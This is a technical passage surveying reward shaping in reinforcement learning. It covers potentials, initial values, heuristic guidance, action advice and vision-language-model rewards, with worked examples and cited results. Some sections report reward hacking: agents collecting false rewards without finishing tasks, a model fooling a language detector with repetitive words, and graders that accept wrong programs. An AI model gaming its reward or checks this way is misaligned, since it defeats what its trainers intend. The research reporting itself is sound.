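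Each of the two wrong estimates keeps the other high, so they fall slowly. The robot enters the study eight times before the value of doing so drops to 0.496, just below the 0.5 for entering the kitchen. It then delivers its first cup. But the kitchen itself started at 0, so the value of entering it falls to 0.25, and on the next run the robot goes back to the study. It makes eleven more detours before its second delivery, which raises the value of entering the kitchen to 0.35. From then on it goes straight there. The wrong potential leads to 19 detours in total, compared with an average of two when the potential is zero everywhere and ties are broken at random.

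The robot recovered because its overestimate led it to make the visits that corrected the error. An underestimate discourages those visits. If the designer had given the kitchen a potential of −1, the value of entering it would be −0.2 after the first delivery. The value of entering the study shrinks toward zero but never becomes negative, so a robot that never explores would never enter the kitchen again. A robot with ε = 0.1 enters the kitchen by chance on one hallway decision in 20. It needs two such entries before the kitchen has the higher estimated value, which takes about 40 decisions on average. Recovery takes much longer on longer routes, because several chance moves have to happen in a row. Wiewiora notes that learners whose values start too low may need time exponential in the number of states and actions to reach a goal, whereas learners with optimistic values need only polynomial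 time when moves have deterministic outcomes.

*Automatic Reward Shaping from Confounded Offline Data* (Li, Zhang and Bareinboim, 2025) turns this asymmetry into the condition that a state's potential should never fall below its true optimal value. The paper studies potentials computed from recordings of other agents, which can mislead when those agents saw something the learner can't. In its example, a walking robot has an optimal value of 5.0 when unsteady and 5.5 when steady. Recordings of an incompetent walker, who could sense the right step size but always chose the wrong one, gave values of about −23 when unsteady and −42 when steady. A potential built on those values penalizes the robot for regaining its balance.

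They also trained agents in a windy maze with lava, using recordings of agents that could sense the wind. After 20,000 steps, the learned action was optimal in 90 percent of states when the potential was an upper bound on the optimal value, but in only 24 to 33 percent when the potential was taken directly from the recorded returns. These learners also used the potential to set their exploration bonuses and cap their value estimates, so a bad potential did damage through these as well as through the shaping reward. The unshaped learner reached only 3 percent, but it was a weak comparison because it assumed rewards between 0 and 1, and the maze had penalties.

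### When early updates point the right way

In *Improving the Effectiveness of Potential-Based Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning*, Müller and Kudenko worked out when an agent can use a potential from the outset. If every Q-value starts at Q_init, the first update of an action moves its value toward the shaped reward plus γQ_init. The value rises only if the shaped reward exceeds (1 − γ)Q_init. Let r be the task reward for an ordinary step, and let s′ have a higher potential than s. Then the potential guides the agent properly if

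r + γΦ(s′) − Φ(s) > (1 − γ)Q_init for a step forward,

r + γΦ(s) − Φ(s′) < (1 − γ)Q_init for a step back, and

r + γΦ(s) − Φ(s) ≤ (1 − γ)Q_init for staying put.

Even a perfect potential can violate these conditions. If Φ equals V*, the optimal value of each state, every optimal action has a shaped value of 0 and every other action has a negative one. Grześ (2010) points out in his thesis, *Improving Exploration in Reinforcement Learning through Domain Knowledge and Parameter Analysis*, that the agent still has to learn its Q-values, because V* ranks states and the agent doesn't know which state each action leads to.

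Müller and Kudenko tested this potential on a 25-by-25 grid, with the start and the goal in opposite corners and a reward only at the goal. When the Q-values started at 1 or at −1, the agent did not converge within 100,000 steps. When they started at 0, it found short routes quickly but took much longer to settle, because untried actions looked as good as optimal ones.

The inequalities explain both failures. The later grid runs use a discount factor of γ = 0.95, so a starting value of 1 makes the threshold 0.05. An optimal step earns a shaped reward of 0, which is below the threshold, so its value falls and the agent turns to actions it hasn't tried. It has to work through all of them many times in every square. With a starting value of −1, the threshold is −0.05. Near the start, V* is only about 0.09, and a step in the wrong direction earns about −0.009. That is above the threshold, so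 the first wrong step the agent tries looks better than every untried action, and the agent repeats it.

Müller and Kudenko report that a starting value of 0.01 fixed the slow settling. They call this value slightly pessimistic about the optimal actions, a description that would fit −0.01 better.

### Limits on the size of the potential

The final step of a run adds two more conditions. Reaching the goal should raise an action's value, and ending anywhere else should lower it. Because terminal states have zero potential, Müller and Kudenko arrive at

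r − (1 − γ)Q_init < Φ(s) < r_goal − (1 − γ)Q_init

where r_goal is the reward for entering the goal. (For a learner that assigns zero value to everything after the end, Q_init should replace (1 − γ)Q_init here. The two agree when Q_init is 0.)

In either version, all the potentials must fit into a range narrower than r_goal − r. If reaching the goal gives a reward of 1 and other steps give 0, the potentials must span less than 1. A designer who strengthens the hint by giving the square beside the goal a potential of 3 makes the winning move worth 1 − 3 = −2, and the agent's first success teaches it to avoid that move. If every step gives a reward of −1, including the last, no potential meets this condition, and the agent's first updates don't distinguish reaching the goal from just stopping.

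### Shifting the potential

Scaling can't fix a mismatch between the potential and the starting values, but adding a constant can. Müller and Kudenko replace Φ(s) with

Φ(s) + b/(γ − 1)

in every non-terminal state. This adds b to the reward of every step that doesn't end the run. Choosing b = (1 − γ)Q_init − r removes both Q_init and r from the three conditions for ordinary steps. In terms of initial values, the shift replaces Q_init with r/(1 − γ), the return from wandering forever without finishing.

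Terminal potentials have to stay at zero, so the shift has the side effect of adding b/(1 − γ) to the reward for any step that ends the run. With a reward of −1 per step, γ = 0.95 and Q_init = 0, b is 1 and the agent receives an extra 20 at the end of every run, whether it has reached the goal or run out of time.

Both effects appeared in the grid runs, which lasted 250,000 steps and used a potential based on the exact distance to the goal. When only the goal gave a reward, the runs used starting values of −1, 0 and 1, and for each value only the matching b led to the optimal policy. When every step gave a reward of −1, again only the matching b sped up learning, but some of the five runs converged very quickly and others did not converge at all. In the failed runs, the agent hovered around a square where it had hit the 250-step limit in an earlier episode and received the bonus for ending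 there.

They then used a deep Q-network (DQN), which computes Q-values with a neural network, on two standard control problems. In Cart Pole, the agent receives a reward of 1 for each step that it keeps a pole balanced on a moving cart. The potential rewarded an upright pole but ignored the ends of the track. With b at or below zero, agents learned faster and better than without shaping. With b above zero, their scores stayed close to zero, probably because at γ = 0.99, b = 1 would give the agent a reward of about 100 for dropping the pole.

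In Mountain Car, an underpowered car has to rock back and forth to climb out of a valley, and each step carries a penalty of 1. The potential was the car's speed, an imperfect hint because the car must slow down to turn around. Runs solved the task reliably only with b = 0 and b = 1, and the best policies came from b = 1, which cancels the step penalty. Unlike the grid runs, these runs did not get stuck at the time limit.

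### Progress with the wrong sign

With γ = 0.99, moving from a potential of 50 to one of 50.5 earns 0.99 × 50.5 − 50 = −0.005. The agent has made progress and receives a penalty. For positive potentials, this happens whenever the improvement δ satisfies

δ < (1 − γ)Φ(s)/γ

which is 0.505 here. Standing still would have earned −0.5, so the step forward is still the better choice, and the optimal policy is safe. But if the Q-values start at 0, the agent's first experience of progress makes it look worse than every action it hasn't tried. With negative potentials the error is reversed: moving from −50 to −50.5 earns +0.005, a reward for retreating.

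The problem grows with the size of the potential. On a 25-by-25 grid, a distance potential scaled to run from 0 to 1 rises by 1/48 with each step toward the goal. With γ = 0.95, the shaping reward for such a step turns negative once the potential passes about 0.4, so the agent is penalized for moving forward over roughly the last 60 percent of the way.

Müller and Kudenko's remedy is an exponential potential, B^Φ(s), with a base B above 1. The shaping reward for a step that raises Φ by δ is then (γB^δ − 1)B^Φ(s), which is positive whenever B^δ exceeds 1/γ, however high the potential already is. With their base of 32 and γ = 0.95, the reward is positive for any δ above 0.015, so an increase of 1/48, or about 0.021, is enough.

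Grześ compared positive and negative potentials on a chain of squares with the goal at one end. With 128 squares, γ = 0.95 and a reward only at the goal, learning converged with the positive potential but not with the negative one. His negative potential was minus the distance to the goal. At 100 squares from the goal, the resulting shaping reward is about 5.95 for a step forward, 5 for standing still and 4.05 for a step back. All three are large compared with the reward of 1 at the goal, and a learner whose values start at zero will repeat whichever action it tries first.

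### What the guarantee takes for granted

According to a University of Queensland textbook chapter, the shaping guarantee holds only if Q-learning explores endlessly, which no training budget allows. In the grid experiments, every potential left the optimal policy unchanged, but most runs with mismatched values still ended without finding it.

Neural networks weaken the guarantee further. A designer can't easily set a network's initial Q-values state by state. The untrained networks in Müller and Kudenko's experiments gave values between about −1 and 1, depending on their random weights. Updating the network for one state also changes its values for others, so a state's initial value may have changed before the agent reaches it. Wiewiora left continuous state spaces as an open question. The network also has to represent Q* − Φ instead of Q*, which is harder if the potential has sharp jumps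 that the task lacks.

*Rewarding DINO* (2026), which trains a network to score a robot's progress from camera images, warns that the guarantee does not apply to potentials computed from images that show only part of the state. The shaping rewards still cancel within each run, so they preserve the ranking of policies. But the learner may receive different shaping rewards for the same state for no visible reason, which makes its Q-values harder to estimate.

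### Evidence from robots

In *Benchmarking Potential Based Rewards for Learning Humanoid Locomotion*, Jeon, Heim and colleagues (2023) used PPO to train a simulated MIT Humanoid to run at commanded speeds. They started from a basic reward for following the commands, then added terms for an upright torso, a body height of 0.6 metres and well-aligned leg joints. One group of agents received these terms directly at each step, and another received them as potentials. They ran each version ten times.

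The potentials sped up learning only slightly. Their main advantage was that they needed less careful tuning. When Jeon and colleagues varied each weight from a tenth to ten times its tuned value, performance changed far less with potentials than with direct rewards. A large direct reward for an upright torso was especially harmful, since a running robot has to lean and sway. Final returns with potentials also varied less between runs, with a variance of 0.946, compared with 1.905 for direct rewards and 2.025 for the basic reward alone.

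They had to change the shaping formula to get these results. Training was unstable with the discount factor in the shaping reward, so they set it to 1 there and kept 0.99 in the learner. This gives up exact invariance, but the possible loss is small. Their potentials could total at most 6, so by the bound for a missing discount, the best policy under the modified reward loses at most 6 in discounted return, while the rewards for following commands could be worth up to 1,500.

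More recent work has tested potentials that are wrong more often. *Automating Potential-based Reward Shaping with Vision Language Model Guidance* learns its potential from a model's judgements about which of two images is closer to the goal. To test the effect of errors, Müller and Kudenko replaced the model's judgements with correct ones and flipped them at a chosen rate. They trained a simulated arm to open a door, with 20 runs per setting. When fewer than half the judgements were correct, the agents did worse early on than agents without shaping, but they still learned the task, even when every judgement was wrong. Shaping clearly sped up learning once accuracy reached 60 percent.

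The harm in that experiment stayed small because the potential never exceeded 0.9, while every step with the door open gave a reward of 1, and because the learner found the goal often enough by its own exploration. In five other tasks, adding the learned score directly to the reward interfered with learning in three, whereas potentials improved on the unshaped reward in all five.

A sound potential doesn't guarantee success within a fixed number of training steps either. *Rewarding DINO* used its image scores as potentials on eight robot-arm tasks, with one million training steps each. On most tasks, agents succeeded only with these potentials or a hand-designed dense reward. No agent solved the assembly task with any reward, so that failure is weak evidence about the potential's quality.

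The clearest recent failure comes from *RECREG* (2026), a method for learning under safety rules that an automaton tracks. Its potential was the length of the shortest path from the automaton's current state to a set of target states. This potential slightly destabilized training with the paper's own learner, which converged to a suboptimal policy. With another learner, QL-λ, the policy collapsed to the safest possible behaviour and earned no reward. A different shaping scheme, based on cycles in the automaton, improved both learners.

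## Estimating how much an inaccurate value estimate can cost

With potential-based shaping, the agent still has to learn the long-run value of its actions from experience. Other methods replace part of that learning with the designer's estimates, which can shorten training much more. But a wrong estimate can then change which policy the agent learns, so the designer needs some idea of how much return the agent could lose.

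### Replacing part of the future with a guess

Cheng, Kolobov and Swaminathan (2021), in *Heuristic-Guided Reinforcement Learning*, start from a heuristic h(s), the designer's guess at the best return available from state s. They change both the reward and the discount factor:

r̃ = r + (1 − λ)γh(s′)  and  γ̃ = λγ

The mixing coefficient λ lies between 0 and 1. In Q-learning, the new estimate for an action becomes

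r + γ[(1 − λ)h(s′) + λ max Q(s′, a′)]

The value of the next state is now a weighted average of the designer's guess and the learner's estimate. At λ = 1 the agent solves the original task, while at λ = 0 it only has to learn which action gives the highest sum of the immediate reward and the discounted guess for the next state.

A smaller λ also shortens the period over which rewards count. With γ = 0.99, that period is roughly 1/(1 − γ) = 100 steps, and setting λ = 0.95 reduces it to about 17, so the learner needs fewer samples. Cheng and colleagues suggest raising λ during training so that the guess gradually loses its influence.

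A designer would get the same optimal policies by adding the ordinary shaping reward γh(s′) − h(s) and running the learner with the discount factor λγ. The mismatch between the two discount factors, γ and λγ, is the reason h can change the best policy. It is deliberate here, but would be a bug in potential-based shaping.

### A bad heuristic in a chain of ten states

Cheng and colleagues show the danger on a chain of ten states. The agent starts in state 3, and a run is effectively over when the agent reaches either end. There is a small reward two steps to the left. Going right brings a penalty at first, but with γ = 0.9 the best policy is to always go right. With λ = 0.5 and a heuristic of zero everywhere, the agent instead went left for the nearby reward.

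They then tried two other heuristics. With the bad one, the true value of that short-sighted policy, the agent still missed the optimal policy at λ = 0.5 but found it as λ approached 1. With the good one, the value of acting at random, the agent reached the optimal return at λ = 0.5 and below, even though random behaviour earns less from the starting state than the short-sighted policy.

The paper's caption gives three rewards: 0.1 for going left from state 2, −0.2 for going right from state 4 and 0.1 for going right from state 5. With only these rewards, the agent would do best to shuttle between states 5 and 6. The pattern in the reported results also appears in a chain with simpler rewards, where the agent gets 0.1 for leaving at the left end, 1 for leaving at the right end and nothing else. From state 3, going left returns 0.09 and going right returns 0.9⁶, or about 0.53.

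Suppose the bad heuristic is the value of always going left, which is 0.1 in state 2 and falls by 10% with each state to the right. At λ = 0.5, going left is worth 0.09. On the way right, the agent collects heuristic rewards worth about 0.061 in total, and the final reward shrinks to 0.45⁶, or about 0.008. Going right therefore looks worth only 0.069, so the agent goes left. The value of going right rises to 0.11 at λ = 0.7 and 0.31 at λ = 0.9, while the value of going left stays at 0.09. The agent switches to going right at a λ of about 0.64.

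The value of acting at random is 0.08 in state 3 and 0.70 in state 9, compared with optimal values of 0.53 and 1. These guesses are much too low, but they rise toward the better exit. Using them with λ = 0.5, the agent values going right at 0.116 and going left at 0.084, so it correctly goes right.

### Bounding the loss

Cheng and colleagues split the return that a learned policy π gives up into two parts:

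V(π*) − V(π) = regret + bias

Regret is the loss from not having fully solved the modified problem, and more training can reduce it. Training longer at the same λ doesn't remove bias, which is the loss from solving the modified problem instead of the real one. A lower λ makes regret easier to reduce within a fixed budget but can increase bias. In the simpler chain at λ = 0.5, a fully trained agent with the bad heuristic loses 0.53 − 0.09 = 0.44, all from bias.

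Suppose that h is within ε of the true optimal value V* in every state, after the designer adds whatever constant gives the closest fit. Then

bias ≤ [(1 − λγ)/(1 − γ)]² ε

The proof's earlier steps simplify to 2γ(1 − λ)ε/(1 − γ), which is tighter than the published bound and, like the bias itself, goes to zero as λ approaches 1. With γ = 0.99 and λ = 0.95, the published bound is about 35ε and the tighter one is 9.9ε.

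Both bounds can still be far too high, because they are calculated as if the agent met the largest error in any state on every step. In the simpler chain, the bad heuristic is exact at the ends and 0.95 too low in state 9, so adding the best constant to it still leaves ε at about 0.48. At λ = 0.5, the published bound is 14 and the tighter one is 4.3, although no policy can earn more than 1 in this task.

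The constant can take any value because adding the same number to every h(s), including those of terminal states in a task that ends, doesn't change the agent's choices. The sizes of the differences between states matter as well as their order, although Cheng and colleagues conclude that only the order matters. Suppose one action gives a reward of 1 and ends the run, while another leads to a state worth 1 and is therefore worth 0.9. If the designer doubles the heuristic, the order of the states stays the same, but at λ = 0 the second action looks worth 1.8.

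### Why overestimates are worse for this method

A more detailed bound separates the two directions of error:

bias ≤ (1 − λ)γ(U + O)

U is the sum of the underestimates, V* − h, over the states that the optimal policy visits, discounted by λγ per step. O is the sum of the amounts by which h exceeds the optimal value of the modified problem, over the states that the learned policy visits, discounted by γ per step. With γ = 0.99 and λ = 0.95, an error of 1 on every step adds about 17 to U but 100 to O. Underestimates in states that the optimal policy doesn't visit add nothing to U, but overestimates there can draw the agent off the optimal route.

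In the simpler chain, the bad heuristic makes O zero and U about 1.03, which gives a bound of 0.46, compared with an actual loss of 0.44. But a designer has to know the optimal policy and its values to calculate U, so the formula is more useful for judging which errors matter than for predicting the loss in a new task.

Cheng and colleagues call a heuristic improvable if, in every state, at least one action satisfies

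E[r + γh(s′)] ≥ h(s)

For such a heuristic, O is never positive, whatever the learned policy. The true value of any policy is improvable, so a designer can safely use returns from a poor controller if the estimates are accurate. Both heuristics in the chain are also improvable, so the condition does not protect against underestimates on the optimal route.

A heuristic can fail to be improvable even if it never overestimates the true value. Suppose a household robot earns a reward of 1 for loading the dishwasher from the kitchen, and the hallway next door is worth 0.9. The designer sets the hallway's heuristic to its true value but the kitchen's to 0. At λ = 0.5, entering the kitchen is worth 0.45 in the modified problem, while standing in the hallway forever is worth 0.74, because the robot collects the hallway's heuristic on every step. The robot stays in the hallway for any λ below about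 0.72 because the hallway's heuristic is too high relative to the kitchen's.

### Results on simulated robots

Cheng and colleagues tested the method on five tasks in the physics simulator MuJoCo, using soft actor-critic (SAC), a standard algorithm for learning continuous movements. In one task, an arm received −1 on every step until its tip reached a target. The heuristic was the current reward minus 100 times the distance to the target. The other four tasks involved a hopper, a running "cheetah", a swimmer and a humanoid. For each one, the researchers saved 50 policies from an earlier training run, recorded about 500,000 steps of their behaviour and trained a network to predict the returns. The guided agents also began by imitating the recordings.

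Each setting used 30 random seeds. With the distance heuristic, the arm reached the best performance quickly, while SAC with the original reward and SAC with potential-based shaping both struggled. The learned heuristics also sped up the other tasks, though the cheetah gained little and the swimmer may have settled on a worse policy. Potential-based shaping did even worse than the original reward.

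Cheng and colleagues say this is because SAC is sensitive to the scale of rewards, which shaping changes, and because shaping doesn't shorten the horizon. The arm task makes the first explanation plausible. With γ = 0.9, standing still at a distance of 0.2 from the target earns a shaping reward of about +2, twice the size of the task's own penalty. However, they tuned SAC's learning rates on the original reward and reused them for shaping, while they tuned λ separately for each task. The comparison is therefore weak evidence against well-scaled potentials.

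In three of the five tasks, the best setting kept λ nearly constant, at 0.5 for the arm, 0.95 for the hopper and 0.99 for the cheetah, so the guarantee that the bias eventually disappears did not apply to those runs. On the hopper, raising the constant above 0.98 hurt performance, so the shorter horizon helped. A shorter horizon alone wasn't enough, since agents with a lower discount and a heuristic of zero did no better than agents that only started from imitation.

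They also tried making the heuristic pessimistic by giving unfamiliar states the lowest return in the recordings. This helped slightly on the cheetah but did worse than the ordinary learned heuristic on the humanoid and the swimmer. Lowering some guesses this way doesn't make a heuristic improvable, for the same reason as in the hallway.

### Predicting the values of actions

Designers can also give the learner a predicted Q-value for every action in every state before learning starts. *Can Q-Learning be Improved with Advice?* (Golowich and Moitra, 2021) studies this setting. It uses "regret" differently from Cheng and colleagues, to mean the total reward lost during learning compared with acting optimally from the first step.

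The simplest case is a bandit, a task with one state in which each action, or arm, gives a random reward. Suppose two arms give average rewards of 0.9 and 0.8, and the designer predicts 0.5 for the first and 0.8 for the second. An agent that trusts the predictions always chooses the second arm. Its rewards average 0.8, as predicted, so it never discovers that the prediction for the first arm is wrong. On average, it gets 0.1 less per step than it would from the first arm, or 100,000 less over a million steps.

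Golowich and Moitra's remedy is to ignore the predictions for an initial share β of the steps. (They call this share λ, but it is unrelated to the mixing coefficient.) During this phase, the agent chooses the arm with the highest upper confidence limit, which is the arm's average reward so far plus a margin that shrinks each time the arm is tried. Afterwards, the agent follows the predictions, but first moves any prediction that falls outside its arm's confidence limits to the nearer limit.

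With a million steps and β = 0.01, the agent tries the first arm about 8,300 times and the second about 1,700 times while exploring. The margin for the first arm is then about 0.083, so its prediction rises from 0.5 to about 0.817. This exceeds 0.8, so the agent chooses the first arm from then on. The total loss from the error is about 170.

The agent can correct an overestimate without a separate exploration phase. If the designer predicts 0.9 for the first arm and 1.0 for the second, the agent starts with the second arm. After about 5,700 tries, that arm's upper limit drops below 0.9, and the agent switches for good, having lost about 570 in reward.

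In a task with many states, the predictions are a *distillation* of the true Q-values if, in every state, the best action's prediction is at least its true value. An approximate version allows a small shortfall, or accepts another action that is nearly as good. The *fooling set* F contains the predictions that can mislead the agent, which either put a worse action at or above the true value of the best one or overestimate the best action itself. If the best action is worth 0.9, predicting 0.6 for an action worth 0.3 does no harm, because 0.6 is still below 0.9.

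The table below gives the bounds for S states, A actions and T steps, leaving out logarithms and factors for the length of an episode. The last column gives their size for 10,000 state-action pairs, 100 of them in the fooling set, and β = 0.01.

| Predictions | Regret is at most of order | Example |
|---|---|---|
| None | √(SAT) | 100√T |
| A distillation | √(βSAT) + √(\|F\|T) | 20√T |
| Arbitrary | √(SAT/β) | 1,000√T |

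The designer accepts a guarantee that is ten times worse if the predictions are bad in exchange for one that is five times better if they are good. A larger β narrows both differences. Even in the worst case, the average loss per step shrinks toward zero, which it never does for an agent that simply relies on its predictions.

The number of wrong predictions is a poor measure of how much harm they do. Golowich and Moitra describe a bandit in which one arm is worth 1 and all the others slightly less, and the designer predicts the lower value for every arm. Only one prediction is wrong, but because the predictions are all the same, they don't help the agent find the best arm, and it has to explore as much as it would without them. If the wrong prediction were for one of the worse arms instead, the agent would only have to rule out that arm.

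With many states, errors also spread from one state to the next through the Q-learning updates. Golowich and Moitra therefore give each state its own exploration phase, which ends when the agent has narrowed down that state's value enough. They proved their results for learners that keep a table of values, not for neural networks.

### Whether experience can correct the guess

Cheng and colleagues' analysis favours low guesses, while Golowich and Moitra require that the guess for the best action not be low. The recommendations differ because the learners use the guess differently once data arrive.

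In heuristic-guided learning, the heuristic h is part of the reward and stays the same however often the agent visits a state. Suppose the robot's designer gives the study a heuristic value of 1.5, but its true value is 0.81 because the robot has to go back through the hallway to the kitchen. The other heuristic values are correct. At λ = 0.5, going to the study and staying there is worth 1.23 in the modified problem, while delivering the cup is worth 0.9, so the robot prefers the study. It can stay there indefinitely without learning that the guess was wrong, because each step gives it the same heuristic reward. The robot prefers the study for any λ below about 0.83.

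If Golowich and Moitra's learner received the same guess as its predicted value for entering the study, each visit would provide evidence against the guess, and the learner would lower its prediction. Low guesses are the danger here, as with initial Q-values, because they keep the agent from trying the actions that would correct them.

If experience will eventually replace the guess, the designer should therefore err on the high side, as Li and colleagues recommend for potentials, especially for actions that may be best. If the guess remains in the reward, it is safer to err on the low side and keep the estimates for neighbouring states consistent. Raising λ to 1 removes the guess from the reward and lets experience replace it, provided that the agent still explores enough by then to leave the places the heuristic led it to.

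### Rewards from vision-language models

Many designers now get their guesses from vision-language models, which take images and text as input. The model compares the agent's behaviour with an instruction such as "climb down the ladder", and the training program adds a reward when the two seem to match. A false positive is a reward for behaviour that doesn't fulfil the instruction, and a false negative is a missing reward for behaviour that does.

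In *The Dark Side of Rich Rewards*, Huang, Liu and colleagues (2024) trained agents with two such reward models in three environments: the video game *Montezuma's Revenge*, a Minigrid task of touching objects in the right order, and Crafter, a two-dimensional survival game. They compared these agents with plain PPO and with an agent that received only an exploration bonus. Higher scores are better.

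| Reward used in training | Montezuma | Minigrid | Crafter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Task reward only | 0.151 | 24.9 | 16.8 |
| With exploration bonus | 0.174 | 55.5 | 19.7 |
| With model that sees the latest frame | 0.142 | 12.4 | 9.4 |
| With model that sees recent changes | 0.150 | 19.4 | 10.8 |

Agents guided by either reward model did worse than agents with no guidance. The models gave high scores to recordings played backwards and to instructions with "do not" in front. In *Montezuma's Revenge*, agents received rewards even for falling off cliffs.

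To separate the effects of the errors, Huang and colleagues replaced the model with simulated rewards computed from the internal state of *Montezuma's Revenge*. The agent had to leave through a door. All but one of the guided agents also had an exploration bonus.

| Simulated instruction reward | Exploration bonus | Success rate | Area under learning curve |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | No | 0% | All runs failed |
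| Perfect | No | 100% | 0.287 |
| None | Yes | 100% | 0.550 |
| Perfect | Yes | 100% | 0.608 |
| Small false rewards near each target | Yes | 73.3% | 0.183 |
| Rewards in any order | Yes | 16.7% | 0.051 |

In the last version, the agent kept returning for the reward for the final instruction, "walk left to the door", without first fetching the key. The exploration bonus was not enough to stop this.

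Huang and colleagues treat the run without instruction rewards as the extreme case of false negatives, and conclude that false positives do more harm. That holds for agents with an exploration bonus, because the bonus let them solve the task without instruction rewards. For agents without the bonus, removing every instruction reward lowered the success rate from 100 percent to 0.

Another test removed a percentage of the correct rewards in one version and added small one-off rewards to the same percentage of the map in the other. The false rewards lowered the final score more. But a percentage of the map can cover many more places than the same percentage of a list of subgoals, so the two versions may have contained different numbers of errors.

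Their theoretical argument applies Cheng and colleagues' bound, treating a false positive as an overestimate in h. They argue that false positives can make O grow without a useful limit, while false negatives leave the bound on the bias unchanged. The first claim fits the robot that stays in the study. The second claim is too strong, because underestimates on the optimal route increase U, and they accounted for the entire loss in the ten-state chain.

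A reward model that makes few mistakes in testing can make many in training. In one experiment on Crafter, a reward model had a precision of 0.98 on held-out examples, so only 2 percent of its rewards were false, yet its agent scored far below plain PPO. (The fixed list of instructions may also have contributed, since it didn't cover zombie attacks.) Precision depends on how often the agent succeeds. Suppose a model recognizes 97 percent of successes and wrongly rewards 1 percent of everything else. If half the test examples are successes, 99 percent of its rewards are correct. Early in training, perhaps one moment in a thousand is a success, so only about 9 percent of its rewards are correct. The agent also learns to repeat whatever earns the false rewards, which makes them more frequent.

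Huang and colleagues reduced the false positives by giving each reward only once, and only above a threshold that about 90 percent of correct examples pass. They also subtracted an amount that grew with how often the signal had recently appeared. Together, the changes raised the single-frame model's score on Minigrid from 12.4 to 37.5. Adding an exploration bonus raised it to 57.7, slightly above the 55.5 for the bonus alone. On Crafter, the subtraction lowered the score from 9.4 to 8.0, because the agent has to eat and drink repeatedly to survive.

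More recent models still make both kinds of error. *RoboReward* (2026) found that Gemini Robotics-ER 1.5, a model trained on robot data, gave a robot only 2 points out of 5 for successfully opening a drawer, and overrated some failures. In *From Demonstrations to Rewards* (2026), a policy trained only on a vision-language model's rewards for assembling a nut collected more and more reward without ever completing the task. *VLAW* (2026) reports that asking a model for a yes-or-no verdict produced too many false successes. It instead counted a run as a success only when the model gave "yes" a probability above 0.8, accepting more missed successes in exchange. This substantially reduced the false positives on 40 hand-labelled runs.

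Work on training language models, where a program or another model marks the answers, shows more clearly when false negatives (correct answers marked wrong) matter. *TinyV* (2025) proves, under assumptions about the training algorithm, that false negatives reduce what the model learns from each step. *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse* (2026) tested an extreme case in which the marker rejected every answer in English, so nearly all correct answers were marked wrong at first. Training started slowly but recovered as one model, Qwen, learned to answer in Chinese and another, OLMo, learned to fool the language detector with repetitive English words. When a marker rejects every answer in a subject, the model has no such workaround and can't improve from training on that subject.

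The errors in these systems are also consistent, whereas random noise tends to average out over many attempts. *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky* (2026) cites an audit of two public sets of programming tasks, in which 25 to 28.5 percent of the audited tasks accepted at least one wrong solution. The same wrong program passes every time, so a model that finds it is rewarded each time it repeats it.

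## Using advice about actions that may be bad

A person watching a robot often finds it easier to recommend an action, such as "turn left here", than to estimate the value of a state. The designer can turn this advice into a potential for each action, add a bonus to the recommended action when the agent is choosing, or have the agent follow the recommendation on some of its steps. With any of these methods, the agent can recover from bad advice, but only under conditions that are easy to get wrong. One published proof that the agent recovers contained an error that went unnoticed for about five years.

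### Potentials for actions

Because a state's potential can't favour one action over another, Wiewiora, Cottrell and Elkan gave a potential to each pair of state and action in 2003. The shaping reward becomes

F = γΦ(s′, a′) − Φ(s, a)

where a′ is the action the agent takes next. The terms cancel along a run as they do for state potentials, and −Φ(s, a) remains. Each Q-value is now too low by the potential of that particular action, so the agent has to add the potential back before it compares actions. It should choose the action with the highest Q(s, a) + Φ(s, a).

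In the three-square corridor, moving down from the middle square was worth 0.9 and moving up 0.729. Suppose the designer correctly advises moving down and gives that action a potential of 0.5, with 0 for moving up. The shaped Q-value for moving down is then 0.4, while the value for moving up stays at 0.729. If the programmer leaves out the correction, the agent moves up because the correct advice lowered the shaped Q-value of moving down.

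With the correction, the equivalence between potentials and starting values also holds for individual actions. Bad advice in this form is a wrong starting value for one action, which the agent can revise with experience.

### A guarantee that failed

People usually give advice as approval ("good, keep going right"), which is hard to convert into potentials by hand. *Expressing Arbitrary Reward Functions as Potential-Based Advice* (Harutyunyan, Devlin and colleagues, 2015) gives the example of an adviser who wants to encourage the same action in two neighbouring states. If both get a potential of 1 and there is no discounting, the shaping reward for moving from one to the other is zero, so the encouragement is lost.

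Their solution, dynamic potential-based advice, lets the agent learn the potential. The adviser supplies any bonus B(s, a). Alongside its ordinary Q-values, the agent learns a second table Φ, which predicts the discounted sum of −B. Once Φ has settled,

Φ(s, a) = −B(s, a) + γΦ(s′, a′)

on average, so the shaping reward γΦ(s′, a′) − Φ(s, a) equals B(s, a) on average. The minus sign is there to make this work.

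Because Φ changes during training, Harutyunyan and colleagues had to extend the cancellation argument to changing potentials. They summed the shaping rewards from time 0 and found that −Φ₀(s, a) remained, where Φ₀ is the potential at the start of learning. If Φ starts at zero everywhere, the agent has nothing to add back and can choose actions by its shaped Q-values alone. They concluded that any bonus could be used without changing the optimal policy.

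Behboudian, Satsangi and colleagues (2020), in *Useful Policy Invariant Shaping from Arbitrary Advice*, found the mistake. The sum from time 0 gives the right answer only for the first state and action the agent encounters. When the agent compares actions at time t, the remaining shaping rewards add up to −Φₜ(s, a), where Φₜ is the potential at time t. Suppose that by step 500 the potential of an advised action has fallen to −1.3 while that of another action is still 0. The shaped Q-value of the advised action is then 1.3 too high relative to the other, even though both potentials started at zero. The mistake would have been harmless if the potentials depended only on the state, because Φₜ(s) shifts the Q-values of all actions in that state by the same amount.

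The original paper's other result, that the shaping reward equals the adviser's bonus on average, already implied that something was wrong. It means that an agent choosing by its shaped Q-values ends up maximizing the task reward plus that bonus. This is the same naive bonus that sent the bicycle round in circles, so no proof that it is harmless for every possible B can be correct.

The original experiments were unlikely to expose this because all their advice was helpful. In a 20-by-20 grid with the goal in the bottom right corner, the adviser rewarded moves right and down. In a cart-pole task, it rewarded pushing the cart in the direction the pole was leaning. In both tasks, agents with advice learned faster than those without it, and Behboudian and colleagues reproduced the speed-up.

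They then built a case with bad advice. In a two-by-two grid, the agent gets a reward of 1 for reaching the goal, which ends the run, and the adviser gives a bonus of 1 for every step away from the goal. The discount factor is 0.3. An agent next to the goal can enter it, which is worth 1. If it instead steps away and back forever, it earns the bonus on every second step, which is worth 1/(1 − 0.3²), or about 1.10. The agent therefore gets more by never entering the goal, even with such heavy discounting.

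The agents in this experiment used Sarsa, a relative of Q-learning whose updates use the value of the action the agent takes next instead of the value of the best action. In results averaged over 50 runs, the agent with the learned potential never converged to the optimal policy. To check whether it had stopped exploring too early, Behboudian and colleagues raised the initial share of random actions from 0.1 to 0.3 and 0.5, but the agent still failed to converge to the optimal policy.

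### Why the correction spoiled good advice

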